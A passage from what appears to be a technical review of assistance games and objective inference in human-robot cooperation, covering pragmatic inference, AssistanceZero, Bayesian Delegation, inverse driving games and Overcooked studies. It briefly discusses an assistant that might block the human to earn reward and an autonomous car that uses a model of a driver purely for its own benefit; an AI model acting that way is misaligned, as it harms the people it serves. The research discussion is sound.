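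$$\pi_2(b\mid s,\mu,a;\theta)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,\mu,a,b;\theta)\big),\qquad \mu'(\theta)\propto\pi_2(b\mid s,\mu,a;\theta)\,\mu(\theta).$$

$Q$ is the return that the pair can expect. It depends on μ′ because the machine's later help depends on what it has inferred. The solution is a fixed point at which her choices and the machine's interpretations of them agree. The algorithm finds a fixed point for each step, working backwards from the end of the task.

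In one simulated cooking task, the human wants soup but the machine starts out believing that she wants salad. She takes the same actions whether the machine is literal or pragmatic, and on her second turn she waits. The literal machine doesn't recover from its mistake. The pragmatic machine infers that she would have added spinach on that turn if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup.

The table shows how often the pair cooked the right dish when there were four possible recipes:

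| Human's β | Literal human and machine | Pedagogic human and pragmatic machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Both players change between the columns, so the table doesn't show what a pragmatic machine would achieve with a human who isn't teaching.

These solutions take a lot of computation. If the human has three actions and there are six recipes, the coordinator has to consider 3⁶ = 729 decision rules for her at every step, each combined with every machine action. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove this search. A candidate plan for the machine consists of an action $a$ now and a later plan $v(b)$ for each thing the human might do. Because she knows θ, the algorithm can work out her best action directly.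 If $\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)$ is the value of plan σ for a human with objective θ, then

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=r(s;\theta)+\gamma\max_b\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\alpha_{v(b)}(s',\theta).$$

Malik and colleagues' method searches only over the machine's actions, and they prove that the result is still optimal. For a noisy human, the method averages over her choice probabilities instead of taking the maximum. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while theirs solved the six-recipe problem in 0.31 seconds.

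The solutions to these larger problems also involve signalling. A sandwich needs meat and two portions of bread, and soup needs meat, one portion of bread and two tomatoes. While the machine prepares the meat, a human who wants soup adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing, even though adding bread would be useful. With this signalling, the pair always made the right meal, whereas a literal pair failed up to half of the time in larger versions of the problem.

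### When the human may not be teaching

A pragmatic machine draws strong conclusions, which can be wrong if the human isn't teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give an example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* in which both kinds of machine can fail. A human and a machine are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block, then the machine places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect block loses 1.

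A literal human who wants the wide shape always builds at the side. One who wants the tall shape is indifferent, so she builds at the side half of the time. If a literal machine initially gives the wide shape probability μ, a block at the side raises this to

$$\mu'=\frac{\mu}{\mu+\tfrac12(1-\mu)}=\frac{2\mu}{1+\mu},$$

which is below one half whenever μ is below one third. A literal machine that starts at 20% goes up to 33% and puts the last block on top. If the human had started on top instead, it would have put the last block at the side. Either way she can't get the wide shape, however rational the machine believes her to be.

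A pragmatic machine takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape and a block on top to mean the tall one. The signal costs nothing, since each is a correct first block for its shape. But this machine misreads a literal human who wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side. With the wide shape at 20%, and both players choosing without noise, the pair earn on average:

| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
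|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic machine | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Literal machine | 1.6 | 1.6 |

This order is an instance of the general result by Milli and Dragan. Let $H_0$ be the literal human and $R_0$ the machine's best response to her. Let $H_1$ be a pedagogic human who does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does, and let $R_1$ be the machine's best response to $H_1$. If $U$ is the payoff they share, then

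$$U(H_0,R_1)\le U(H_0,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_1).$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each machine is the best response to its own human, and the middle one holds because $H_1$ improves on $H_0$. So a pragmatic machine with a literal human never earns more than a literal machine with a pedagogic human. But the choice of which machine to build depends on how much each wrong assumption about the human loses compared with the right one, which this ranking of total earnings doesn't show. In the block game, both wrong assumptions lose 0.4, so the pragmatic machine earns more on average if over half of the people teach.

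Milli and Dragan used data from an experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid towards a goal. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour either was safe or took away two points, which gives eight possible rewards. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would watch them, and also earned money for the learner's points. A machine then guessed the reward from each demonstration.

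The literal machine guessed more accurately even when people were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic machine had been more accurate with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly. The results differ partly because people vary. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal machine's hardly changed. The pragmatic machine would still have been more accurate, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

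Giving the pragmatic machine a model that predicted people better didn't help, and Milli and Dragan show that it can even hurt. Their example can be adapted to the kitchen. Three cooks want salad and six want soup. One of the salad cooks and two of the soup cooks start with the knife, and the others start with something that gives away their dish. An accurate model therefore has a third of each group starting with the knife. A machine that uses this model, and starts by treating the two dishes as equally likely, still gives each a 50% probability after seeing the knife. A worse model, in which two-thirds of the soup cooks start with the knife, raises the probability of soup to 67%, which favours the right dish for two of the three cooks who start with the knife. The error in the model happens to offset the error in the machine's starting probabilities.

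Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic machine gives the human more control even if its model of her is wrong, because her actions have more effect on what it does. In the block game, someone who learns how the pragmatic machine reacts can get either shape from it, but she can never get the wide shape from the literal machine. This advantage matters more to people who use a machine repeatedly than to those meeting it for the first time. It also depends on users being fairly careful. In their model with a moderately noisy literal machine (inverse temperature 1), a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape from 20% to 71% if the human's β is 5, but only to 31% if it is 1. Their tests used no human participants.

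### Agreeing on what actions mean

Teaching works only if both players read the signals in the same way. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours seems natural, but if she expects the machine to bring the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue to get the red one. Both conventions are equilibria, but if the two players follow different ones, they always get the wrong object. Similarly, in the sandwich example, adding bread at once could mean "sandwich" just as well as waiting does, and the pair can finish the sandwich on the second turn either way.

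One reply is that people tend to settle on the most obvious convention, which game theorists call a *focal point*. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that what the human would do alone can serve as one. Their method starts from the literal human, finds the literal machine's response, then the human's response to that machine, then the machine's response to that human. They prove that one such round reaches an optimal equilibrium if each objective has its own signals and using them carries no penalty. The method also partly answers the objection that people don't compute equilibria, because the human has to think only one step beyond the literal machine. But it doesn't help with the buttons, because someone alone has no reason to press either one, which leaves the method without a starting point.

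Partners can also develop a convention through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which the human acts on private information and the assistant responds to her action. It provides efficient algorithms that let both players learn nearly optimal policies without a coordinator. The result shows that practice can replace prior agreement, but it doesn't show that people would learn this way, because the human's algorithm is prescribed too.

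Much of the benefit disappears when the human isn't pedagogic. Malik and colleagues varied the simulated human's behaviour in a task with four recipes. The human and robot made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human was pedagogic, even if she was noisy. When she was literal, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she wasn't. In a very preliminary pilot study, Malik and colleagues also found some encouraging evidence that people do teach a robot they are working with.

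### AssistanceZero

The largest assistance game so far avoids the equilibrium problem by fixing a model of the human in advance and training the machine to respond to it. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helps people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the human sees the blueprint. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid in which each cell holds one of ten block types, counting air. A player has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any moment. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The assistant can do some jobs, such as digging out the foundations, without knowing much about the house, but others require precise information.

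Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, and the shared reward also varied with what the human did, so the easiest thing to learn was to stop building. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by keeping the human from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

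AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It is based on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know what each move leads to and what it is worth, but here both depend on a goal that the assistant can't see. The network therefore has four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each block type at each location in the goal, and a prediction of the human's next action. Each simulated line of play in the search goes as follows:

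1. The assistant picks an action that looks valuable or that it has rarely tried.
2. The search draws a human action from the network's prediction and computes the next state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goals that the network considers possible.
4. After repeating these steps until it reaches a new situation, it uses the network's estimate of future reward there and updates the value of the actions that led to it.

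The assistant uses the results of many such simulations to choose its real action. Training then adjusts the policy to better match this search's choices, and the predictions to better match the actual goals and human actions.

How well this works depends on the model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with an experienced player as assistant, and compared eight models. One was trained with PPO to build houses with some randomness, which approximates a soft response. It predicted people's actions poorly and built far too efficiently, finishing 99% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for the real participants. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted people well but built too slowly, with the best version finishing 41%. The model they chose, piKL, combines imitation with planning. It predicted people's actions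 almost as well as pure imitation did and finished 75%. Assistants trained with piKL models also generally worked best with the other simulated humans.

Two baselines imitate the way developers train language models. One learned to predict human actions in 10,000 simulated sessions and acted when it was confident, like an autocomplete tool. The other had further training on recordings of the experienced human assistant. The table shows results on houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training:

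| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| piKL | none | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| piKL | autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| piKL | trained on human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
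| piKL | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistant did just as well with the search switched off after training, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once each with the assistant trained on human recordings, AssistanceZero and an expert human, in varying order. They weren't told which assistant they had. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the expert's at 4.0 and that of the assistant trained on recordings at 1.7. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the rest itself.

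The AssistanceZero study is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce an assistant that people find useful. The comparison with the weaker assistant is less conclusive, because that assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from. The study also doesn't show whether people taught the assistant. In the formal model, the human's action depends only on the current state and her goal, so she doesn't plan around what the assistant believes. Any teaching in AssistanceZero's training therefore came from behaviour that the human model had learned from the recordings.

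The participants also had a definite objective, because the researchers gave them a blueprint. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that people in general may have no single reward function to infer. Uncertainty about which reward function a person has doesn't cover the possibility that she has none because some of her values can't be weighed against each other. The objection matters little when someone wants either soup or salad, but it matters more when she is designing her own house and can't say how much privacy she would give up for more light. A machine that considers only complete reward functions will still assign more probability to one of them as it observes her, even if none of them describes her.

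## How should an agent act while it is still unsure of its partner's objective?

A helper usually has to start work before it knows what its partner wants, even when the useful jobs depend on the goal. An agent in this position repeats four steps for as long as the task lasts:

1. It predicts what the partner would do next under each objective she might have.
2. It observes what she actually does.
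3. It updates the probability of each objective.
4. It makes a new plan with these probabilities and carries out the first action.

As in the assistance game, the third step uses Bayes' rule, and $\mu(\theta)$ is the probability of objective θ. Any of the earlier models of the partner can supply the predictions. The fourth step raises a new problem, because the agent has to act while several objectives are still plausible.

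### Setting a table or packing boxes

A woman is about to set a table or pack some boxes, and a robot in the room considers the two equally likely. The plates are in a cupboard. The boxes are on the other side of the room, and the robot is standing in the direct path to them. If she is setting the table, she steps towards the cupboard with probability 0.8. If she is packing, she does so with probability 0.3, because her way round the robot sometimes takes her in that direction. After she takes one step towards the cupboard, the probability that she is setting the table is

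$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3}\approx0.73 .$$

A second step raises it to 0.88.

An observer who forgets that the robot is in the way might think that a packer would step towards the cupboard only one time in ten. That observer's estimate jumps to 0.89 after one step and 0.98 after two. The second step can also mislead an observer who remembers the robot. If a packer who has started to walk round the robot will probably keep going, the second step is almost as likely under either task, and the probability should stay close to 0.73.

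Suppose that helping with the right task gives a reward of 3, helping with the wrong one gives 0, and a neutral chore such as sweeping the floor gives 2. If the table has probability $p$, fetching cutlery gives an average reward of $3p$, so the robot should do it only if $p$ is above 0.67. One step is enough, since $p$ is then 0.73. The forgetful observer would make the same choice, so its error would do no harm. If the chore gave 2.5, the threshold would be 0.83. The robot with the correct model would then keep sweeping until the second step, while the forgetful one would fetch cutlery after the first, expecting an average reward of 2.67 but getting 2.18.

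### One objective or the whole belief

The simplest way to plan is to pick the most likely objective $\hat\theta$ and act as if it were certain. The alternative is to average the value of each action over the whole belief:

$$a_{\text{single}}=\arg\max_a Q(s,a;\hat\theta),\qquad a_{\text{whole}}=\arg\max_a\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\,Q(s,a;\theta).$$

A robot that plans for a single objective never sweeps the floor, because it treats one task as certain and expects a reward of 3 for helping, whichever task that is. Suppose the woman first steps away from the cupboard and then towards it. The probability that she is packing rises to 0.78 and then falls back to 0.57. The single-objective planner keeps helping with the boxes, for an average reward of 1.7, while the whole-belief planner switches to sweeping, for a reward of 2.

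The average still leaves out what the robot will learn later. This makes no difference if the robot can change jobs freely, but suppose it can't, two rounds of work remain, and rewards are given per round. After the partner has taken one step towards the cupboard, committing to the table has an expected reward of 4.36 over both rounds. If the robot sweeps for one round first, there is a 66% chance that it will see another step towards the cupboard. That would raise the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, and the robot would then commit to the table. Otherwise it would keep sweeping. This plan has an expected reward of 4.42, so waiting is slightly better even though 0.73 is already above the threshold. Working out such plans exactly means solving a partially observable decision problem, which is why many systems use one of the two simpler rules instead.

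### Working out who is doing which job

Sometimes both partners know the goal and are unsure only about how to divide the work. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, studied this with simulated cooks who all know the recipe but can't communicate. Their method, Bayesian Delegation, keeps a probability for each way of allocating agents to sub-tasks. With two cooks and two sub-tasks, there are four allocations: the cooks can split the sub-tasks in two ways or work together on either one. If allocation $\alpha$ gives agent $i$ the sub-task $T_i$, then

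$$\mu'(\alpha)\;\propto\;\mu(\alpha)\prod_i\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*_{T_i}(s,a_i)\big).$$

The prior favours allocations that the cooks can complete quickly and rules out sub-tasks that nobody can start yet. It resets whenever a cook finishes a sub-task or a new sub-task becomes available.

Each cook then acts on the single most likely allocation. If that allocation gives it a different sub-task from its partner's, it predicts the partner's movements with a simple model and plans around them. If both have the same sub-task, it works out a joint plan as if it controlled both cooks, then carries out its own part. Joint planning can lead cooks to pass food across a counter that neither can walk around.

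Acting on one allocation has an advantage here that it lacks in the table example, because the cooks coordinate easily if they all pick the same allocation, even if another would have been slightly faster. They also update their beliefs only on the history that everyone has seen, not on private knowledge of their own intentions, which helps keep their beliefs aligned.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three recipes in each of three kitchens and stopped every run after 100 time steps. They compared it with four alternatives. One kept the prior but never learned from behaviour, one learned but started with equal probabilities, one never let two cooks share a sub-task, and a greedy one took whichever sub-task it could finish soonest. The table shows the average number of steps, so lower is better.

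| Method | Two cooks of this type | Three cooks of this type | Paired with another type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Never learns from behaviour | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Starts with equal probabilities | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Never shares a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

With two cooks, the sensible prior accounts for most of the improvement. Learning from behaviour saves only about two steps, which is close to the margin of error. With three cooks, whose plans can clash in more ways, it saves about seven. Learning also helps with recipes that the cooks can finish in several orders, where cooks that don't learn may each hold an ingredient while waiting for the other to put theirs down. With unfamiliar partners, Bayesian Delegation did no better than the version with equal starting probabilities, within the margin of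 error. Both did far better than the two methods that can't plan shared work.

Wang and colleagues also asked 45 people to watch pairs of simulated cooks and judge what each was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than the alternatives did. This supports it as a model of how people read intentions, but none of these people cooked with the system, so the result doesn't yet support it as a partner for people. One weakness of the method in joint work is that a cook who has passed the lettuce across the counter can't tell that its part of the job is over, so it doesn't move on to the next task.

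### Learning which jobs a person wants

Two people may agree on the goal and still care who does what. Someone unloading a dishwasher may want to handle the glasses herself and leave the cutlery to the robot. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, divide the reward into three parts: one for the task, one for the robot's own constraints and one for the jobs the person prefers. Only the third part is unknown to the robot. The robot plans on its whole belief about it, and assumes that the person expects the robot to choose the best action to go with hers:

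$$P(b\mid s;\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\beta\max_a r(s,a,b;\theta)\Big).$$

With this optimistic model, the robot doesn't need to know how the person has adapted to it, but the model fails if she has adapted. In the soup game, an observer who assumed that the human expects the machine to match her would make the same mistake as one who ignores the machine. Similarly, a packer who expects the robot to step aside will head straight for the boxes, so the optimistic model would give a probability closer to 0.1 than to 0.3.

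Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of the robot on a simulated tidying task in which the partners had to lift heavy objects together. One version also received a bonus for actions likely to reveal the person's preferences. When the person made no mistakes, both versions reached the best possible reward in later rounds if she was optimistic or treated every robot action as equally likely. When she was deliberately teaching, a robot built on the pragmatic model of Fisac and colleagues did better.

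Five people then tried four robots in a pilot study. In the last of three rounds, the pairs earned 86% of the best possible reward with the bonus, 72% without it, 62% with a robot that used maximum entropy IRL to learn one combined reward, and 48% with the pragmatic robot. The order suggests that these people expected the robot to do its part and weren't trying to teach it. But the sample is too small to rank the robots, and Zhao and colleagues did no statistical tests.

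### Inferring costs from motion

In traffic, agents choose speeds and steering angles instead of sub-tasks, and a robot may have less than a second to respond. Robotics researchers often model such encounters as *dynamic games*, in which each agent picks a path that minimises its own cost while taking the others' paths into account. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, use the following cost for car $i$ at an intersection:

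$$J^i=\sum_t\Big[\lVert p^i_{t+1}-g^i\rVert^2+0.1\,\lVert u^i_t\rVert^2+400\,\max\big(0,\,d_{\min}-\lVert p^i_{t+1}-p^{j}_{t+1}\rVert\big)^3\Big].$$

Here $p^i$ is the car's position, $g^i$ its goal, $u^i$ its acceleration and steering, and $p^j$ the position of the other car. The last term becomes large when the cars are closer than $d_{\min}$. The robot knows its own goal but has to infer whether the other driver is turning left or going straight.

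An *inverse dynamic game* infers such unknowns from recent motion. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, write the problem as

$$\max_\omega\;P(\zeta\mid\omega)\quad\text{such that the agents' policies are an equilibrium under }\omega ,$$

where ζ is the observed motion and ω contains the unknown cost parameters. To solve it, an algorithm can guess the parameters, compute the equilibrium and compare the predicted paths with the observed ones. It then changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the gap, and repeats. Once the paths fit, the same equilibrium supplies both a forecast of the other driver and the robot's own plan. The robot carries out the start of this plan, then repeats the calculation with new observations.

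The costs needn't come from a formula like the one above. Sun and Murphey (2025), in *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, first train a model $\bar\pi$ of how each agent moves, without regard to the others. They then learn a cost $\ell$ for interactions, such as coming too close, by assuming that each agent minimises

$$\sum_{k\ne j}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi^j,\pi^k)\big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^j\,\Vert\,\bar\pi^j\big),$$

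so that it avoids others while staying close to its usual behaviour. They trained on 50 recordings of five simulated agents crossing a shared space. Their robot kept a safer distance than one that used only $\bar\pi$, and did about as well as a planner with the true costs. However, the first stage learns from recordings in which the agents were already avoiding each other. It could mistake some of that avoidance for individual habit, much as the observer in the soup game mistook adaptation for taste. Sun and Murphey describe their results as preliminary.

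### When the motion fits several objectives

Maximum likelihood returns only the parameters that fit the motion best. Before reaching an intersection, a driver who will turn left may move in almost the same way as one who will go straight. Many goals then fit equally well, and the estimate can be close to arbitrary. A robot that plans with this estimate may speed into the intersection and detect the other car's left turn too late to stop.

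Jain and colleagues estimate a probability distribution over the other driver's goals instead. They train a neural network on recorded encounters that aren't labelled with the drivers' goals. One part of the network turns the last 15 time steps of motion into a distribution over hidden variables, and another turns samples of those variables into possible goals. During training, a game solver computes the paths that the sampled goals would produce, and the network is adjusted so that those paths match the recordings more closely. Training takes about 14 hours. On the road, the network can draw 1,000 possible goals in about 7 milliseconds, because inferring them no longer requires the solver.

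They tested several planners in 1,500 simulated encounters. The table shows how often the cars came too close in the encounters where the other car turned left. A "collision" here means that the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the other driver's goal.

| Robot plans on | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| The whole belief | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The most likely goal in that belief | 0.78% | 2.24% |
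| Maximum likelihood, random starting guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, starting guess from the prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| A random goal from the prior, ignoring the motion | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Maximum likelihood was hardly safer than ignoring the motion. Most of the improvement came from combining the motion with a good prior, and planning on the whole belief added less. The percentages in the first column are consistent with 129 encounters per planner, so the difference between the top two rows is probably a single collision. Those in the second column are consistent with 580 encounters, with 5 collisions for the whole belief and 13 for the most likely goal. In these encounters, the robot that planned on the most likely goal sometimes entered the intersection at the same time as the other car, and both had to brake. When the other car went straight, that robot was more efficient,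 because the whole-belief planner sometimes made room for a turn the other car didn't make.

The prior was good because the network trained on the same even mix of left turns and straight crossings that it faced in the tests. At a real intersection, the mix might differ by time of day or by town, and a network trained on the wrong mix would be less safe. The simulated drivers also solved the same game as the robot, using their true goals.

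In a second experiment, the belief stays uncertain when it should. One car follows another on a single-lane road, and an observer tries to infer the rear driver's preferred speed. If the front car is faster, the rear driver can travel at the speed she prefers, and the belief narrows around it. If the front car is in her way, a patient driver and an impatient one look the same, so the belief stays close to the prior. The robot in front of the boxes also makes the woman's steps less informative, though to a lesser extent.

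Evidence other than motion can settle such cases. In a further test, Jain and colleagues gave the network a picture of the other car, using colour as a stand-in for turn signals. Blue cars turned left and red ones went straight. With the picture, the robot could identify the driver's goal before seeing the car move. When the other car turned left and arrived first, the robot's collision rate fell from 1.57% to zero. When the other car went straight, the robot swerved less.

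### Updating a belief many times a second

Bayesian methods have often been too slow for real-time use because they solve many games for each update. Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026), in *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, avoid this for *differential games*, in which agents act in continuous time. They assume that the players are already in equilibrium. Let $V_i(x)$ be the total cost that player $i$ still has to pay from state $x$, $Q_i(x)$ the cost of being in that state, and $u_i^\top R_iu_i$ the cost of effort. In equilibrium,

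$$Q_i(x)+u_i^\top R_iu_i+\nabla V_i(x)^\top\dot x=0 ,$$

which means that the remaining cost falls exactly as fast as the player pays it. If $Q_i$ and $V_i$ are weighted sums of known features, each measurement of the state and the players' inputs gives a few linear equations for the unknown weights $W$. Together with the equations for the player's best input, they have the form $y=\Phi W+\text{noise}$. With a normal distribution as the prior, the new estimate is

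$$m'=m+K\,(y-\Phi m).$$

The estimate $m$ moves towards a value that fits the new measurement. The matrix $K$ makes the step large when the estimate is uncertain and small when the measurement is noisy. For example, if a weight's estimate is 1 and a direct measurement gives 3 with the same variance, the new estimate is 2 and its variance is half as large. The algorithm can then discard the measurement, so the computation per update doesn't grow as the interaction continues.

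Bianchin and colleagues first tested this on a simulated game with known solutions. After 30 measurements of one player, they drew 10,000 possible sets of weights from the belief and simulated the next six seconds for each. They used these simulations to build a band around the predicted motion. With 99% confidence, a path drawn from the belief has at most a 5.31% chance of leaving the band. This guarantee covers only paths drawn from the belief. The real partner could leave the band far more often if she isn't in equilibrium or if the features don't capture what she wants.

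Their second test simulated a human and a robot sharing control of one movement, with each having more influence in some positions than in others. The estimated costs were accurate where the system had been and remained uncertain elsewhere. Tests with people and an extension to objectives that change during the interaction remain future work. A normal distribution has only one peak, which suits a question such as how much a partner dislikes effort. It can't represent the belief that a driver will either turn left or go straight, because the average of the two goals may be a place where the driver doesn't want to go. The method also needs both players' inputs, which a robot can measure more easily when it shares a steering wheel with someone than when it watches them from another car.

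### Using the partner's response

The planners at the intersection compute their own path and the other driver's together, because each affects the other. A robot can also use its effect on the other driver deliberately. In Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, the car predicts how a driver would respond to each thing it might do, using a reward function learned by IRL from human driving. If $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the actions of the robot car and the human driver, the car chooses

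$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R}R_R\big(x,u_R,u_H^*(x,u_R)\big),\qquad u_H^*(x,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(x,u_R,u_H).$$

In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car acts as the leader in a Stackelberg game, which means it chooses its actions by predicting how the other driver will respond. A car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles would wait for a gap and merge behind them, which the paper describes as physically safe but defensive and hard for others to understand. Sadigh and colleagues' car may instead merge in front of a driver because it expects her to brake. It also blocks two lanes to make a driver move into a third, and backs up slightly at an intersection so that a waiting driver goes first. Programmers did not write rules for these manoeuvres. The paper's user study suggests that the car can change people's driving in the intended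 ways.

When the car and the driver are each waiting for the other, backing up helps them both, but merging in front of her may help only the car. The planner uses her reward $R_H$ only to predict her actions, and maximises its own reward $R_R$. Suppose that merging ahead gives the car a reward of 3 and the driver −5, while merging behind gives the car 1 and the driver 0. The car will merge ahead, although their combined reward would be higher if it merged behind. If it gave her reward a weight of λ relative to its own, as in Villin and Dimitrakakis's model of altruism, it would merge ahead only if $3-5\lambda>1$, that is, if λ were below 0.4. With a weight of zero, the car is using an accurate model of the driver purely for its own benefit, which is arguably not coordination. An overview in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes the resulting actions as more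 assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. These benefits to traffic are real, but they don't show that the driver who had to brake gained anything.

Influence also makes uncertainty more dangerous. The formula assumes that the driver will make her best response, but she may not have seen the car. If a crash reduces the car's reward by 100, merging ahead is better than merging behind only if the probability that she brakes is above 98%. A car that planned only for her most likely response would merge ahead whenever she was more likely than not to brake.

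A robot can even make a wrong prediction come true. Suppose the robot stays in front of the boxes because it expects the woman to set the table. If she wants to pack the boxes but the robot keeps blocking them, she may give up and set the table instead. The robot's prediction would then seem right, but the robot would have learned very little about what she wanted.

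## Does inferring objectives improve coordination with real people?

Most of the methods so far have been tested only with simulated partners. Researchers who test cooperation with people often use a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced this test in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, and later studies have varied the partners, kitchens and recipes.

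### The Overcooked test

The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and take it to a serving hatch. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. Each of the five original kitchens makes cooperation difficult in a different way. For example, the players keep bumping into each other in Cramped Room, and neither can serve a soup alone in Forced Coordination.

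Carroll and colleagues wanted to test agents that train by *self-play*, playing with copies of themselves. Self-play had produced programs that beat experts at Go, but a partner's mistakes have different effects in cooperative games. In their competitive example, the machine chooses a move that should earn it 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the machine gets 7. In the cooperative version, the machine plays for 8 points on the assumption that the human will make the best reply. The human makes a mistake, and the pair gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

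The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the recordings in half. They trained a model of human play on one half by behavioural cloning, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with this model as its partner. This is the induced environment with the roles reversed, since the human's policy is fixed and the machine's is optimised for it. They trained a second cloned model on the other half to stand in for a human in the tests.

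The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the stand-in human. An agent from population-based training, which practises with a group of other learning agents, had the same problem. The agent trained with the human model did much better than both. Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that used a model of its partner. It did well when it had the exact model of the stand-in human, but got stuck in loops when it used the other cloned model.

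Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with just one of the three trained agents. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It did better than both in three kitchens and about as well as the better one in the other two. In some cases it did significantly better with a person than two people did together.

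The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapted to the agent. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to the hatch, even when someone was in the way, and people learned to move. The cloned model used in simulation couldn't learn to do this, so the simulation exaggerated how much harm an inflexible agent does.

The study shows that modelling how people play helps, but it doesn't test whether inferring what they want helps, because the agent was given the reward and learned only a policy for its partner. The cloned model was also more random than a self-play partner, so it may have helped just by putting the agent in more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

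### What a kitchen with one recipe can measure

In the original kitchens the only dish is onion soup, and both players know what it is worth. A machine that inferred this reward perfectly would learn nothing new. It still wouldn't know which pot its partner would use or which way they would walk around the kitchen.

In Coordination Ring, the chefs walk around a narrow loop. Self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go in one particular direction on each part of the job. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. Both directions can earn the same points, so an agent can't work out from the reward which way its partner will go and has to learn this from how the partner moves.

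A person may still care about things other than points, such as serving soup rather than fetching onions. A machine that inferred this preference could predict which job they would choose, but the score counts only soups, so it would not show whether they got the job they preferred. High scores in these kitchens are therefore good evidence that a machine can fit in with its partner's movements, but weak evidence that it has inferred what its partner wants. Villin and Dimitrakakis gave their three chefs different rewards, which makes objectives matter, but the chefs were simulated.

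### Hidden rewards as a way to create training partners

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues treated what people want as part of the problem of zero-shot coordination, which means playing well with a partner never met in training. They presented their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), at a workshop in 2022.

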